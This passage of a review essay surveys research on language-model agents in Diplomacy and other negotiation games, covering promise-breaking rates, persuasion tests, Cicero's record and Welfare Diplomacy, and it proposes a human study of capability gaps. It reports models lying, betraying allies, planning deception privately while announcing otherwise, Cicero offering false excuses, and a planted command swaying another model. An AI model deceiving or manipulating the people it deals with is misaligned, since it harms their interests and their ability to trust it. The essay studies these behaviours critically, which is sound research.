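Two earlier projects adapted language models to Diplomacy more heavily. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on games played by DipNet, giving more weight to orders with high piKL values. The agent plays only the no-press game and chooses orders for one unit at a time. In a mixed group of five agents, none of which planned ahead, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. The researchers estimate that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data as Cicero.

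Xu and colleagues also tested their model without this training, against six DipNets. It scored 0.2% when it had to write all its orders at once and 9.9% when it chose for one unit at a time, so how software prompts a model can greatly affect its score even when the model stays the same. The higher score was still below an equal share of 14.3%, and the training raised it to 29.4%.

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) added planning steps around an unmodified language model. Before replying to a message, the agent considers whether the other player is lying and whether it needs to deceive that player. It also looks up similar situations from games it has played against itself. In full-press games with four copies of Richelieu and three of Cicero, each Richelieu won 6.8% of the time on average and each Cicero 6.0%. The four copies of Richelieu ranged from 6.2% to 7.4%, so the lead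 over Cicero could easily be chance. GPT-4 without the added steps won 0.4% of its games against Cicero and lost 94.6%.

### France against six small models

In the main test in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, each model played France in 20 full-press games against six copies of Devstral Small, stopping after 1925. The score adds up how long France lasted and how many centres it held, with a bonus for winning early:

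score = last year alive + supply centres + (if France wins) years left until 1925

The published scores make sense if the years count from 1900. A France that survives to 1925 with ten centres then scores 25 + 10 = 35, and one that wins in 1920 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot AI | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
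| o4-mini | OpenAI | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | Cohere | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | OpenAI | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Alibaba | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The top six models scored too closely to rank, but they were clearly better than the bottom five. Gemma's score was about what France would get for surviving with four centres, one more than it starts with. The scores correlated fairly well (0.65) with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. One exception was Mistral Small, which had a higher Arena rating than Llama 3.3 but scored seven points lower at Diplomacy.

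All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. It also covers only one power, and a model can score well by learning to handle one weak opponent. Six people would be harder to predict and would not all be fooled by the same trick.

The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of each model's orders as illegal. For most models, the number of illegal orders grew as they gained units, though for o3 it hardly rose. A model may therefore become a less dependable ally as it grows stronger, even if it tries to cooperate.

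Smaller models also wasted many turns by ordering their units to hold, or stay put. Mistral Small gave hold orders 58.9% of the time before the researchers changed its instructions. Three increasingly forceful versions of the instructions cut this to 45.8%, 40.8% and 24.1%. The last version included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and compared the model's units to conquistadors. With that version, Devstral Small playing France won nine of ten games instead of three and captured nearly twice as many centres.

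The main test used simpler instructions because the researchers wanted to see how models behave with little guidance. But even the standard instructions, printed in the *Democratizing Diplomacy* appendix, direct the model to "Expand aggressively" and avoid passive holds. They set a goal of controlling 18 centres, add that "Nothing else will do", and contain no instruction to keep promises. The results therefore show how models behave when instructed to win a game that allows lying.

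### Playing with and without talk

Other powers rated their relationships with o3 much higher than those with Kimi-K2, the other top model. o3 usually built up a large military, and its ratings were unusually high for a power of that size. The researchers suspected that good relationships might hold a player back by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. To test this, they had both models play the same games without messages.

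In games without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. In games with messages, its lead was 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. *Democratizing Diplomacy* attributes the smaller lead to promises and friendships that constrained o3.

The evidence for this is weak. The published margins of error imply that the comparison in the games with talk is uncertain by nearly 5 points in either direction, so o3 could have had the same 3-point lead in those games without the test detecting it. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that chance alone would often produce a change as large as the one between the two sets of games. Even if the change is real, talk may have helped Kimi-K2 more than it hurt o3, for instance by letting Kimi-K2 bully or mislead the small models into giving way.

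As models gained centres, they rated their relationships with other powers much lower, while the other powers' ratings of them stayed closer to neutral. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did not show this decline. A weaker power that judged an alliance by its own rating could therefore be slow to notice that its partner had come to see it as an enemy.

Some models misjudged relationships more than others. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a lower rating than it received in more than 40% of cases, for example calling a power an enemy when that power considered the relationship neutral. Llama 4 Maverick gave a higher rating than it received about as often. A model could agree with another power about how friendly they were and still be unreliable. Kimi-K2's ratings matched the other power's 60–70% of the time, among the best results, but it broke more promises than any other model the researchers tracked.

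### Which messages won over a small model

The researchers also tested persuasion in a position they had set up, in which it was spring 1920, every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and Turkey had a single round of talks to improve those relationships. They told the model playing Turkey which approach to use, and ran 20 trials of each approach with each of three models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Mistral Small played the other six powers.

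Lies and apologies worked much better than reasoned arguments or appeals to empathy or fairness, which had little or no measurable effect. Gemini and DeepSeek were the most successful. GPT-4.1 mini did not significantly change ratings with any ordinary form of persuasion. In a separate condition, the researchers gave Turkey a planted command to use instead of an argument, which also changed many ratings.

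An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, even if the rating rose only one step. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a stricter measure of persuasion in their games with Cicero, where the other player had to change an actual move. Mistral Small might have rated Turkey "unfriendly" and still attacked it. According to the paper's discussion, lies changed ratings only 11% of the time, so even a fairly successful approach usually failed.

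The apologies were "sincere" only in that the instructions asked for sincerity. Mistral Small had no way to check this, and neither would a human player. Worryingly, it responded more to claims it could not verify than to arguments it could have checked against the board. But it was a small model and the only one the researchers tried to persuade, so people or stronger models might respond differently.

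### How often models kept their promises

To see whether models kept their word, the researchers tracked four of them as France, over eight games each. A copy of GPT-4o read France's messages, picked out promises and sorted them into four types:

- Defence: a non-aggression pact or an offer of protection.
- Neutrality: staying out of a conflict.
- Offence: taking part in a joint attack.
- Support: backing another player's units or position.

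If there were several possible promises, the method selected the one to which GPT-4o assigned the highest confidence. A second copy of GPT-4o then compared that promise with France's next orders and classified it as kept or broken.

On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral Small in between. For each model, the table shows the share of each type of promise that it broke, followed in brackets by the share of its promises that were of that type.

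| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% (14.7%) | 10.4% (41.8%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% (7.9%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% (27.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% (13.3%) | 29.9% (30.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) |

All four models broke most of their promises to attack together or give support, and kept most of their promises to stay neutral. Kimi-K2's overall rate of broken promises was high partly because nearly half its promises were about joint attacks. But this explains little of its difference from Gemini, since Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48% of its promises if it had made the same mix as Gemini. The two models differed most in how often they broke promises about defence and neutrality.

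These rates are not directly comparable with Cicero's much lower 0.76% in its games with people, which was a share of all its messages, most of which contained no promise. GPT-4o also used a broader definition of a promise than the parser in that study. It was instructed to count phrases such as "Let's…" and "We should…" as implicit agreements, and to include conditional promises. If France offers to help provided England attacks first, and England does not attack, France has done nothing wrong by staying put, but GPT-4o could mark the promise as broken.

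The judging itself was only moderately consistent. In a check on 50 messages, three versions of the judge agreed 84% of the time. Judges often agree by luck, especially when one answer is much more common than the other, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The three judges were all GPT-4o with different settings for randomness. They agreed 84% of the time (κ = 0.5), which is halfway between the agreement expected by chance, about 68%, and perfect agreement. Because the judges were the same model, they could agree and all be wrong, and the check does not compare them with human judges.

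The comparison used one power, eight games per model and a judge of this quality, so small differences between models mean little. The difference between types of promise is more convincing because it appears in all four models.

### When a broken promise is a mistake

*Democratizing Diplomacy* interprets the pattern as a sign that models understand which promises would limit their freedom, and that they break those while keeping the easy ones. But models that were simply bad at the game would produce much the same pattern.

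A promise of support requires the right order for the right unit at the right time, while a promise to stay neutral usually requires no particular order. The model playing France has to keep the promise in its summary, work out an order that is missing from its list of legal ones, and write it in the correct format. If it makes a mistake and does not correct it when asked, the software orders the army in Burgundy to hold, and the English attack fails just as it would if France had meant to betray England.

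Rejected orders cannot explain all the broken promises, since at most 14% of a model's orders were invalid and it broke at least 66% of its promises of support. But models had particular trouble with support orders. According to the *Democratizing Diplomacy* appendix, they rarely used these orders and often wrote invalid ones. Only about half of the valid orders to support a move succeeded. Some failed because an enemy cut the support, and others because the supported move never took place. In the second case, France may have kept its promise while England moved somewhere else.

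The judge's instructions treated a failure to act as a broken promise. The paper calls its figures betrayal rates and describes the method as a way to detect deception, but the figures measure broken commitments rather than lies.

Promises of neutrality are better evidence of a model's willingness to break its word, because France normally has to act to break one. Gemini broke 10.4% of these promises and Kimi-K2 broke 29.9%. Differences in skill can still distort the comparison. A model that leaves most of its units in place, as Mistral Small had a strong tendency to do, will keep many promises of neutrality without trying. A model may also break an agreement it meant to keep because it forgot it.

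The models broke promises to their neighbours more often than to other powers. This could be calculated betrayal, since neighbours have the most territory worth taking. But promises to neighbours are also much easier to break. France has few ways to attack Turkey early in the game, so it will usually keep a promise to leave Turkey alone, whatever it intends.

The models' private summaries could help separate lies from mistakes, because each model is told to record what it has agreed to do and whether it intends to do it. If France promises support but records a plan to attack Belgium, the promise is close to a lie. If France records that it will give the support but the order is missing or invalid, it has made a mistake. The published rates do not make this distinction. The judge had to label the context of each broken promise, using "chaotic" for those broken without any strategic reason,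 but the rates combine all the labels.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) tests models in games simpler than Diplomacy. The models first wrote a private plan, then publicly announced what they would do, and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, over 90% of the actions that broke an announcement were already in the private plan. For GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the figure was at least 96% in two of the games, one about sharing a restaurant bill and one about avoiding a crowded bar. The rate varied with the situation and was not fixed for each model.

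These results show that models can plan to do one thing and announce another, which makes it harder to dismiss every broken promise in Diplomacy as a mistake. But a player in these simpler games chooses from only a few actions and can hardly get one wrong, whereas a player controlling France with eight units has to write eight correct orders. Planned deception could therefore account for a much smaller share of broken promises in Diplomacy.

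### One model against a weaker and a stronger opponent

Two cases in the *Democratizing Diplomacy* appendix illustrate a planned betrayal and how much a model's conduct can change with its position. In the first, Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral Small played Italy. In the fall of 1906, France demanded that Italy pull back two armies and let a French army into Tuscany. France threatened "war with a French boot on your throat" if Italy refused, and offered to discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps if it complied.

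Italy did everything France asked, but in the spring of 1908 France invaded anyway, using the army that Italy had let in. Kimi-K2 wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany threatened Italy and that moving it to Rome would prepare for further expansion. A formatting error cannot explain this attack. Italy's concession had made it easier, because the French army was already next to Rome.

In the second case, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Turkey agreed, though it still had a defensible position. Russia took Constantinople, kept advancing and eliminated Turkey by the fall of 1905. Near the end, Russia promised Turkey an "honourable exit" if it disbanded its last fleet. Turkey accepted and volunteered some information about Italy's plans.

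The researchers conclude that Kimi-K2 dominates weaker models and submits to stronger ones. This would matter greatly for negotiations between parties of unequal ability, but two selected games cannot establish it. Kimi-K2 played a large France in one game and a threatened Turkey in the other, so it may have been responding to the number of units on each side rather than to its opponent's ability. Researchers could test this by giving Kimi-K2 the same position many times and changing only the opposing model.

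Both victims made the mistake of giving up something they could not take back in exchange for a promise the other side could break on the next turn.

### Do the best liars win?

The software in *Democratizing Diplomacy* grew out of a public event. In June 2025 the media and software company Every launched a livestream in which seven models at a time played full-press Diplomacy. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models from several developers, each allowed up to five messages per negotiation phase. Alex Duffy, who built the game and later became one of the paper's two lead authors, wanted to know which models were trustworthy and which would win under pressure.

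Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* describes dozens of games, some lasting 36 hours. In one, o3 as Italy told Germany that they were allies while plotting against it, and kept up different stories with different players for more than 40 game years. In another sequence, o3 led a coalition to stop Germany from winning, secretly kept Germany alive, and then won. DeepSeek-R1 opened a game by threatening to burn another player's fleet. The Claude models kept seeking peace even when it meant certain defeat.

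Every introduced the results by saying that the most successful models had learned to lie and betray, but they had not learned this by playing, since nobody retrained them between games. Every's stories from the games show that some models could keep up a deception over many turns, which Cicero's planner was not built to do. Every chose the stories from long games because they were entertaining, and they do not show how often each model lied or whether it won because it lied.

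The later measurements do not support a simple link between betrayal and success. Of the four models tracked, Kimi-K2 broke the most promises and came second in the ranking, while Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest and came third. Mistral Small broke promises more often than Gemini and finished near the bottom. The four did not include o3, the model with the most striking reputation for deceit, so its good standing with other powers could reflect reliable conduct or skilful deception.

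The stories about Claude fit the finding that Claude Opus 4 did not turn against other powers as it grew stronger. That may make it a good neighbour, but a model that will not attack a common enemy can still let its ally down without breaking a promise.

### How models' messages differ from people's

A model that negotiates with people also has to write messages they find persuasive. Li and colleagues found weak links between eight negotiation tactics and yearly gains in centres. They also compared the winner of each human game with one randomly chosen loser, and found that winners used the tactics more often at every stage. The comparison took account of how many centres each player held, so it is less likely that winners wrote more simply because they had more units to discuss.

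The researchers then trained statistical models to predict from these tactics whether a player would gain centres that year. The predictions were correct about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple baseline. Discussing specific moves was the most useful predictor, followed by building rapport, while reassurance helped a little. The results fit the view that players want concrete plans from a partner they get on with, but they do not show that adding friendly phrases would win more games.

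Li and colleagues compared people with language models by taking 1,000 negotiations from human games and having three small models write the next reply. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, labelled the tactics in each reply. Its labels agreed moderately well with those of three experts, and more closely than paid online workers' labels did.

None of the three models wrote quite like a person. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, came closest. A version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's step-by-step reasoning was the furthest away, and it differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information about other players. All three had trouble matching the way people share personal thoughts and reassure each other.

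Cicero's language model was small, but it had learned from Diplomacy players, and general reasoning skill does not seem to replace that experience. However, the three models tested here were also small and wrote only single replies. Larger and newer models may adapt their style much better, as GPT-4.5 did when it passed for human in short conversations.

Li and colleagues tried to make the models write more like people by training them on 18,420 human messages sent while the player was gaining centres. The models' style moved closer to that of people, and the Llama model, which had started furthest away, moved the most. The models got better at matching human rapport, compliments and apologies, but still had difficulty with personal thoughts and reassurance.

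The researchers did not test whether the retrained models won more games or kept more promises. They selected training messages by the sender's success and did not screen out lies, so a player's reassurance to an ally could have been included as an example of good negotiation even if the player then took one of the ally's supply centres. A model trained this way might become more agreeable without becoming more trustworthy.

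## What Diplomacy can and cannot represent of a capability gap

A machine can outclass people at Diplomacy by choosing better moves, writing more messages in the time available, predicting the other players more accurately or persuading them more often. In the disclosed games, Cicero chose better moves than people and wrote about twice as many messages, but people were half as likely to adopt its suggestions as another person's. Its results therefore describe a partner with this particular mix of strengths. The rules of Diplomacy also limit what any of these strengths can achieve, and many dealings outside the game have no such limits.

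### Strengths that come apart

Diplodocus, which could not write messages, did well on tactics alone. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player and co-author of the Cicero paper, describes its play in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour. When Diplodocus played Germany, usually an army power, it built mainly fleets and went for Scandinavia. This left its border with France weak, but most French players did not attack because they thought a Germany full of fleets was no threat. As England, it once abandoned its entire homeland, and with it any chance of building new units, then fought its way back and finished in a very strong position. These are one insider's memories, and they do not show how often such gambles failed.

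What a player writes about seems to matter more than how much they write. Li and colleagues found that people who wrote more used more of every negotiation tactic. But in their most accurate model for predicting who would gain centres, message length on its own accounted for 3.7% of the weight, compared with 18.7% for discussing moves.

Understanding another player does not guarantee a better deal either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of a language model bargained over the sale of a car, settling ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The informed agents took in these priorities early and described them accurately in their private reasoning. Yet when only the seller had a list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when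 neither had one. The seller mostly used the information to accommodate the buyer and did not reliably ask for something in return. Making the agents write down what they would give and demand before each offer did not make the final deals more efficient.

General ability also does not reliably predict bargaining power. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models got better prices in simulated consumer sales, whether buying or selling. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The more capable model tended to take the larger share when both models came from the same company, but this pattern did not hold across companies. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models, while Google's kept 48%.

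People ignored most of Cicero's suggestions, which may have protected them from some of its plans. They might have lost more to an agent with the same tactics that was more persuasive, so Cicero's games may understate the risk from such an agent.

### An equal start and a known set of moves

The seven powers start nearly equal, so a better player has to build a lead one centre at a time, in full view of the others. Outside the game, a far more capable party might start with more money or information, or with thousands of copies of itself working at once. The weaker party could then suffer a decisive loss in its first dealing, before learning anything about the other side. Diplomacy is misleading on this point because it gives players time to learn about each other.

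A player can also list everything a neighbour's unit could do next turn, which is how Turkey could check Cicero's route to Rome. The French players who ignored Germany's fleets had the same information but misjudged which of the known moves would come next, so knowing the legal moves does not guarantee seeing a good plan. Outside the game, a much more capable party might have options that the weaker one does not know exist, such as exploiting a software flaw or adding a contract clause whose effect only a specialist would notice. The game therefore exaggerates how well a weaker party can check a plan before agreeing to it.

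### Promises that everyone can check

Players in a blitz game see every move within minutes, so they soon learn whether someone did what they promised, but they do not learn why, which leaves room for false explanations. According to Zijlstra, when Cicero intended something that a player would dislike, its filters could reject every honest message, so it stopped writing to that player. On the next turn it would often open with an excuse such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Players often accepted this and kept working with Cicero, which was by then in a better position. Zijlstra adds that the excuse worked less well when Cicero repeated it to the same person.

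Many agreements take much longer to prove good or bad than those in Diplomacy. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) describes a simulation in which six countries negotiate tariffs and shares of trade. A program checks whether the signed terms are possible and carries them out as far as each exporter's capacity allows. The effects on each economy appear only later, mixed with those of other deals. One simple agent reached agreement in 75% of its negotiations but scored only 57.1 on the simulation's index of economic health, while an agent that learned from the results of its earlier deals scored 68.8. If a partner's promises take years to show results, a person has far less evidence about that partner than a Diplomacy player has after three turns.

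Kong and colleagues also point out that nothing in Diplomacy validates or enforces a promise. In this respect the game can make dealing with a stronger party look more dangerous than it is, because people outside the game can use contracts, deposits and courts. These safeguards help only if the weaker party can tell that something has gone wrong.

Diplomacy may not be able to represent a capability gap that the weaker side doesn't notice. A player who loses Belgium can see the loss, but someone who accepts a poor price may never learn what a better negotiator would have got. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave 69 of the company's employees AI agents that bought and sold belongings for them. In two of the four parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the markets, the same item brought in $2.68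 more when Opus sold it and cost $2.45 less when Opus bought it, while the median price was $12. Yet people rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint.

Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The losses were hypothetical, because Anthropic carried out only the deals from a market in which everyone had Opus, but the participants did not know that when they gave their ratings.

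Seeing everything a program has done may not help people beat it, even when they know they are losing. Dharna and colleagues recount that the poker program Libratus beat top professionals in 2017, although its developers gave them a log every evening of all the hands it had held.

### Why the strong need the weak

Even a very good player needs support from others early on, which gives it a reason to keep its promises. That reason weakens as the player grows, because a power with several units in the same area can support its own attacks. Zijlstra describes a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, then won him over by building fleets and repeatedly giving his units support they did not need. Once he had left himself slightly exposed, it launched what he calls "a crippling attack".

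A party that never needed the weaker side's help would have even less reason to keep its word, so experiments with Diplomacy could overestimate how long cooperation would last in such a relationship. They could also overestimate how much a person learns from a partner's good behaviour, since a partner that needs help will behave well whatever it intends to do later.

The other protection is that players can join forces against a leader or a traitor. DeepMind's agents showed that this threat can keep a potential traitor honest for most of a game. But six people may not be able to stop a party that is far stronger than all of them combined, or one that can talk to each of them privately and keep them divided. The weaker parties may also compete for its favour. In all these cases, Diplomacy overstates how safe the weaker side would be.

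The low stakes of Diplomacy make it harder to tell in which direction its results are biased. A player who trusts the wrong ally loses only a game, so they may take a risk on a stranger that they would never take with their savings. They may also lie more freely than in ordinary life, since lying is part of the fun. Experiments could therefore overstate people's willingness to trust a machine and understate their willingness to deal honestly with it.

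### Unequal relations that do resemble the game

These objections do not apply when very unequal parties depend on each other and each can check what the other has done. For example, Liang and Xu mention that Walmart uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers. A small supplier may have much less information about the market than the agent. But Walmart needs goods, the supplier can refuse an offer, and both sides can count the goods delivered. Diplomacy is a reasonable model of that relationship, and evidence about how people respond to broken promises in the game may well apply to it.

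Checking can also protect a party that bargains badly. In the supply-contract experiments, the weakest group of models agreed to contracts that would lose money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend pairing any weak model with an automatic profit check, which would catch these mistakes but wouldn't make the model a better negotiator. The check works because both sides can calculate the profit from known terms, much as a Diplomacy player can calculate whether an attack will succeed.

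Leverage is less useful if negotiators do not respond to it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave AI buyers and sellers strong or weak positions by varying their alternatives and how much time they had. Most of the models ignored the difference in their opening offers, and they conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak. A weaker party might gain from such poor judgement but could not count on it. Diplomacy at least tests whether an agent understands what it needs from others, because an agent that doesn't will soon run out of allies.

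### Welfare Diplomacy

The standard scoring is a further limit, since every gain is somebody's loss. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed this by rewarding players for disarming. After each winter, every power receives

welfare points = supply centres − military units

Points accumulate until the game ends after a fixed number of years. Each player tries to collect as many as possible, and nobody wins outright. A power with five centres earns five points in a year if it has no units, and none if it has five.

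Disarming is also dangerous. Suppose France and Germany each hold five centres from the first winter of a ten-year game. In the last row of the table, both have disarmed, but France builds two armies in the fifth winter. The following year, France takes Munich and Belgium from Germany, which has no units, then disbands again, and nobody retaliates.

| | France | Germany | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
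| Both keep five units throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both stay disarmed | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| France rearms and attacks | 58 | 40 | 98 |

Peace is far better for both France and Germany than an arms race, but France can gain eight points by betraying Germany. Germany then loses ten, and the pair have a net loss of two because France had to keep its armies for a winter.

Mukobi and colleagues proved that peace can still be stable in a simplified version with at least six players. If everyone waits until the last winter to disband, nobody can gain by cheating, but everyone earns very little. Disbanding earlier earns more and is stable as long as the others can rebuild and take enough centres from a cheat to wipe out the gain. The proof fails if everyone disbands two years before the final year, because the others have too little time to retaliate. A fixed ending weakens the threat of punishment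 in the standard game too.

### What the models did when peace paid

The researchers had seven copies of the same language model play ten-year games, with three rounds of messages per turn and five games for each model. They measured the results with the root Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' average yearly points and takes the seventh root:

welfare = (*u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*₇)^(1/7)

If any player has no points, the whole group scores zero, so the group cannot score well by sacrificing a member. The best peaceful division gives six players five centres each and one player four, for a score of about 4.84. GPT-4 came closest to this among the models, and only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than players choosing their orders at random.

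Copies of GPT-4 took neutral centres, promised each other peace and gradually disbanded their units. More rounds of messages raised welfare, and having none lowered it considerably. The models also took far fewer centres from each other than under the standard rules, so at least some of the aggression in standard Diplomacy probably comes from its scoring.

Mukobi and colleagues then replaced one player with an "exploiter". It played like GPT-4 until three years had passed or the other players had ten or fewer units in total. Then it started conquering, using an agent that Anthony, Eccles and colleagues had trained for no-press Diplomacy. Once it held more than ten centres or two years remained, it went back to collecting points.

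A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. In one game, England lost a home centre to Germany but still described Germany as keeping its non-aggression pacts. In a game with two exploiters, Turkey lost all its centres to Russia and wrote that it remained optimistic about everyone's commitment to peace. These models kept cooperating with a tactically stronger player that had plainly turned on them, which would be a worrying failure in dealings across a capability gap. But the researchers ran only one game for each choice of exploiter, with language models from 2023.

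People might be much less trusting. Members of the online Diplomacy community who commented on the rules thought all seven players were extremely unlikely to make an early agreement and keep it, and they expected betrayals near the end. But they had not played the variant, and Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that it has no established group of skilled human players.

Later studies have used Welfare Diplomacy with newer models. *DSGBench* (2025), a set of strategy games for testing language-model agents, includes it. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* had seven copies of Google's gemma-4-31B play four-year games. Welfare was higher when they could exchange meaningful messages than when they played in silence or received random ones. When the players used two languages, the translation programs sometimes turned "disarmament" into "armament", and games with more of these mistakes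 had more conflicts and failed orders. All the players were copies of one model, so the experiment does not show whether newer models are harder to exploit.

Welfare Diplomacy makes lasting cooperation worthwhile for all seven players, which the standard game cannot do. But players still start out equal, know which moves are possible, and soon see each other's orders, so it is no better than the standard game as a model of a party with overwhelming advantages.

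### Hanabi and Overcooked

The card game Hanabi and the video game Overcooked remove the conflict between players altogether. Everyone on the team gets the same score, so nobody has a reason to lie. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to build shared sequences. In Overcooked, they prepare meals together in a cramped kitchen. Bakhtin and colleagues describe both as proposed tests of whether an agent can cooperate with people it has not practised with.

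The two games can show whether a person and a machine understand each other's habits. When the pair fails, the cause is confusion or lack of skill, whereas a failed alliance in Diplomacy may also come from well-founded distrust. Mukobi and colleagues object that games of pure cooperation leave out negotiation and commitment. Methods that succeed in these games also may not transfer to language. Some agents learned to work with people in Overcooked by practising with many different artificial partners, but Bakhtin and colleagues argue that this cannot work for language, which allows far too many possible conventions.

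### A proposal for a better test

No published Diplomacy experiment seems to have varied an agent's strength while keeping the same human players. The design proposed below would do this, and it has two partial precedents. *Democratizing Diplomacy* put different models in the same seat against identical opponents, but the opponents were all machines. Project Deal gave the same people stronger and weaker agents, but the agents negotiated for them.

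Sixty people would each play 15 games, with six people and one agent at every table. Each person would play five games against each of three versions of the agent (weak, medium and strong), in random order. That makes 150 games in total. Each version would play 50, the same number as each agent played in the Diplodocus tournament. Wongkamjan and colleagues paid each player $70 a game, and at that rate the players' pay would come to $63,000.

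The three versions would use the same language model and differ only in how well they plan. A later round could keep the planner fixed and vary the language model, to separate the effects of tactics and persuasion. This separation would be imperfect, because an agent like Cicero writes about the moves it has planned, and better plans may themselves be more persuasive.

Each person and each version of the agent would keep one invented name throughout, with a public record of results. Players would know that one opponent in each game was a machine, but not which. Over several games, they could learn that a certain player was strong or always made the same excuse. Cicero's opponents in the league could hardly learn such things from one game to the next.

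| What to measure | How | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Before seeing the orders, people estimate how likely a player is to keep a promise | Their estimates are too high, and the error grows with the agent's strength |
| Persuasion | Compare people's planned orders with their final ones | A stronger agent changes more plans, including in ways that hurt the person |
| Losses | Count the centres people lose after relying on a promise | Losses stay high even after several games with the same agent |

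If people expected the strong agent to keep 80% of its promises and it kept 60%, they would be trusting it 20 percentage points too much. The same calculation for human opponents would show whether people trusted the agent too much because it was a machine or because it was a strong player. Researchers would need to ask for these estimates on randomly selected turns, because asking every turn would make people more suspicious than usual.

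A second stage could relax the rules one at a time. The agent might start with two extra units, or players might see each other's orders only after a delay of one game year. A bonus that shrinks with each lost centre would raise the stakes without risking players' own money. If people's losses rose sharply when they saw orders late, that would suggest that seeing them promptly had protected people, and that results from the ordinary game should not be applied to agreements that are slow to check.
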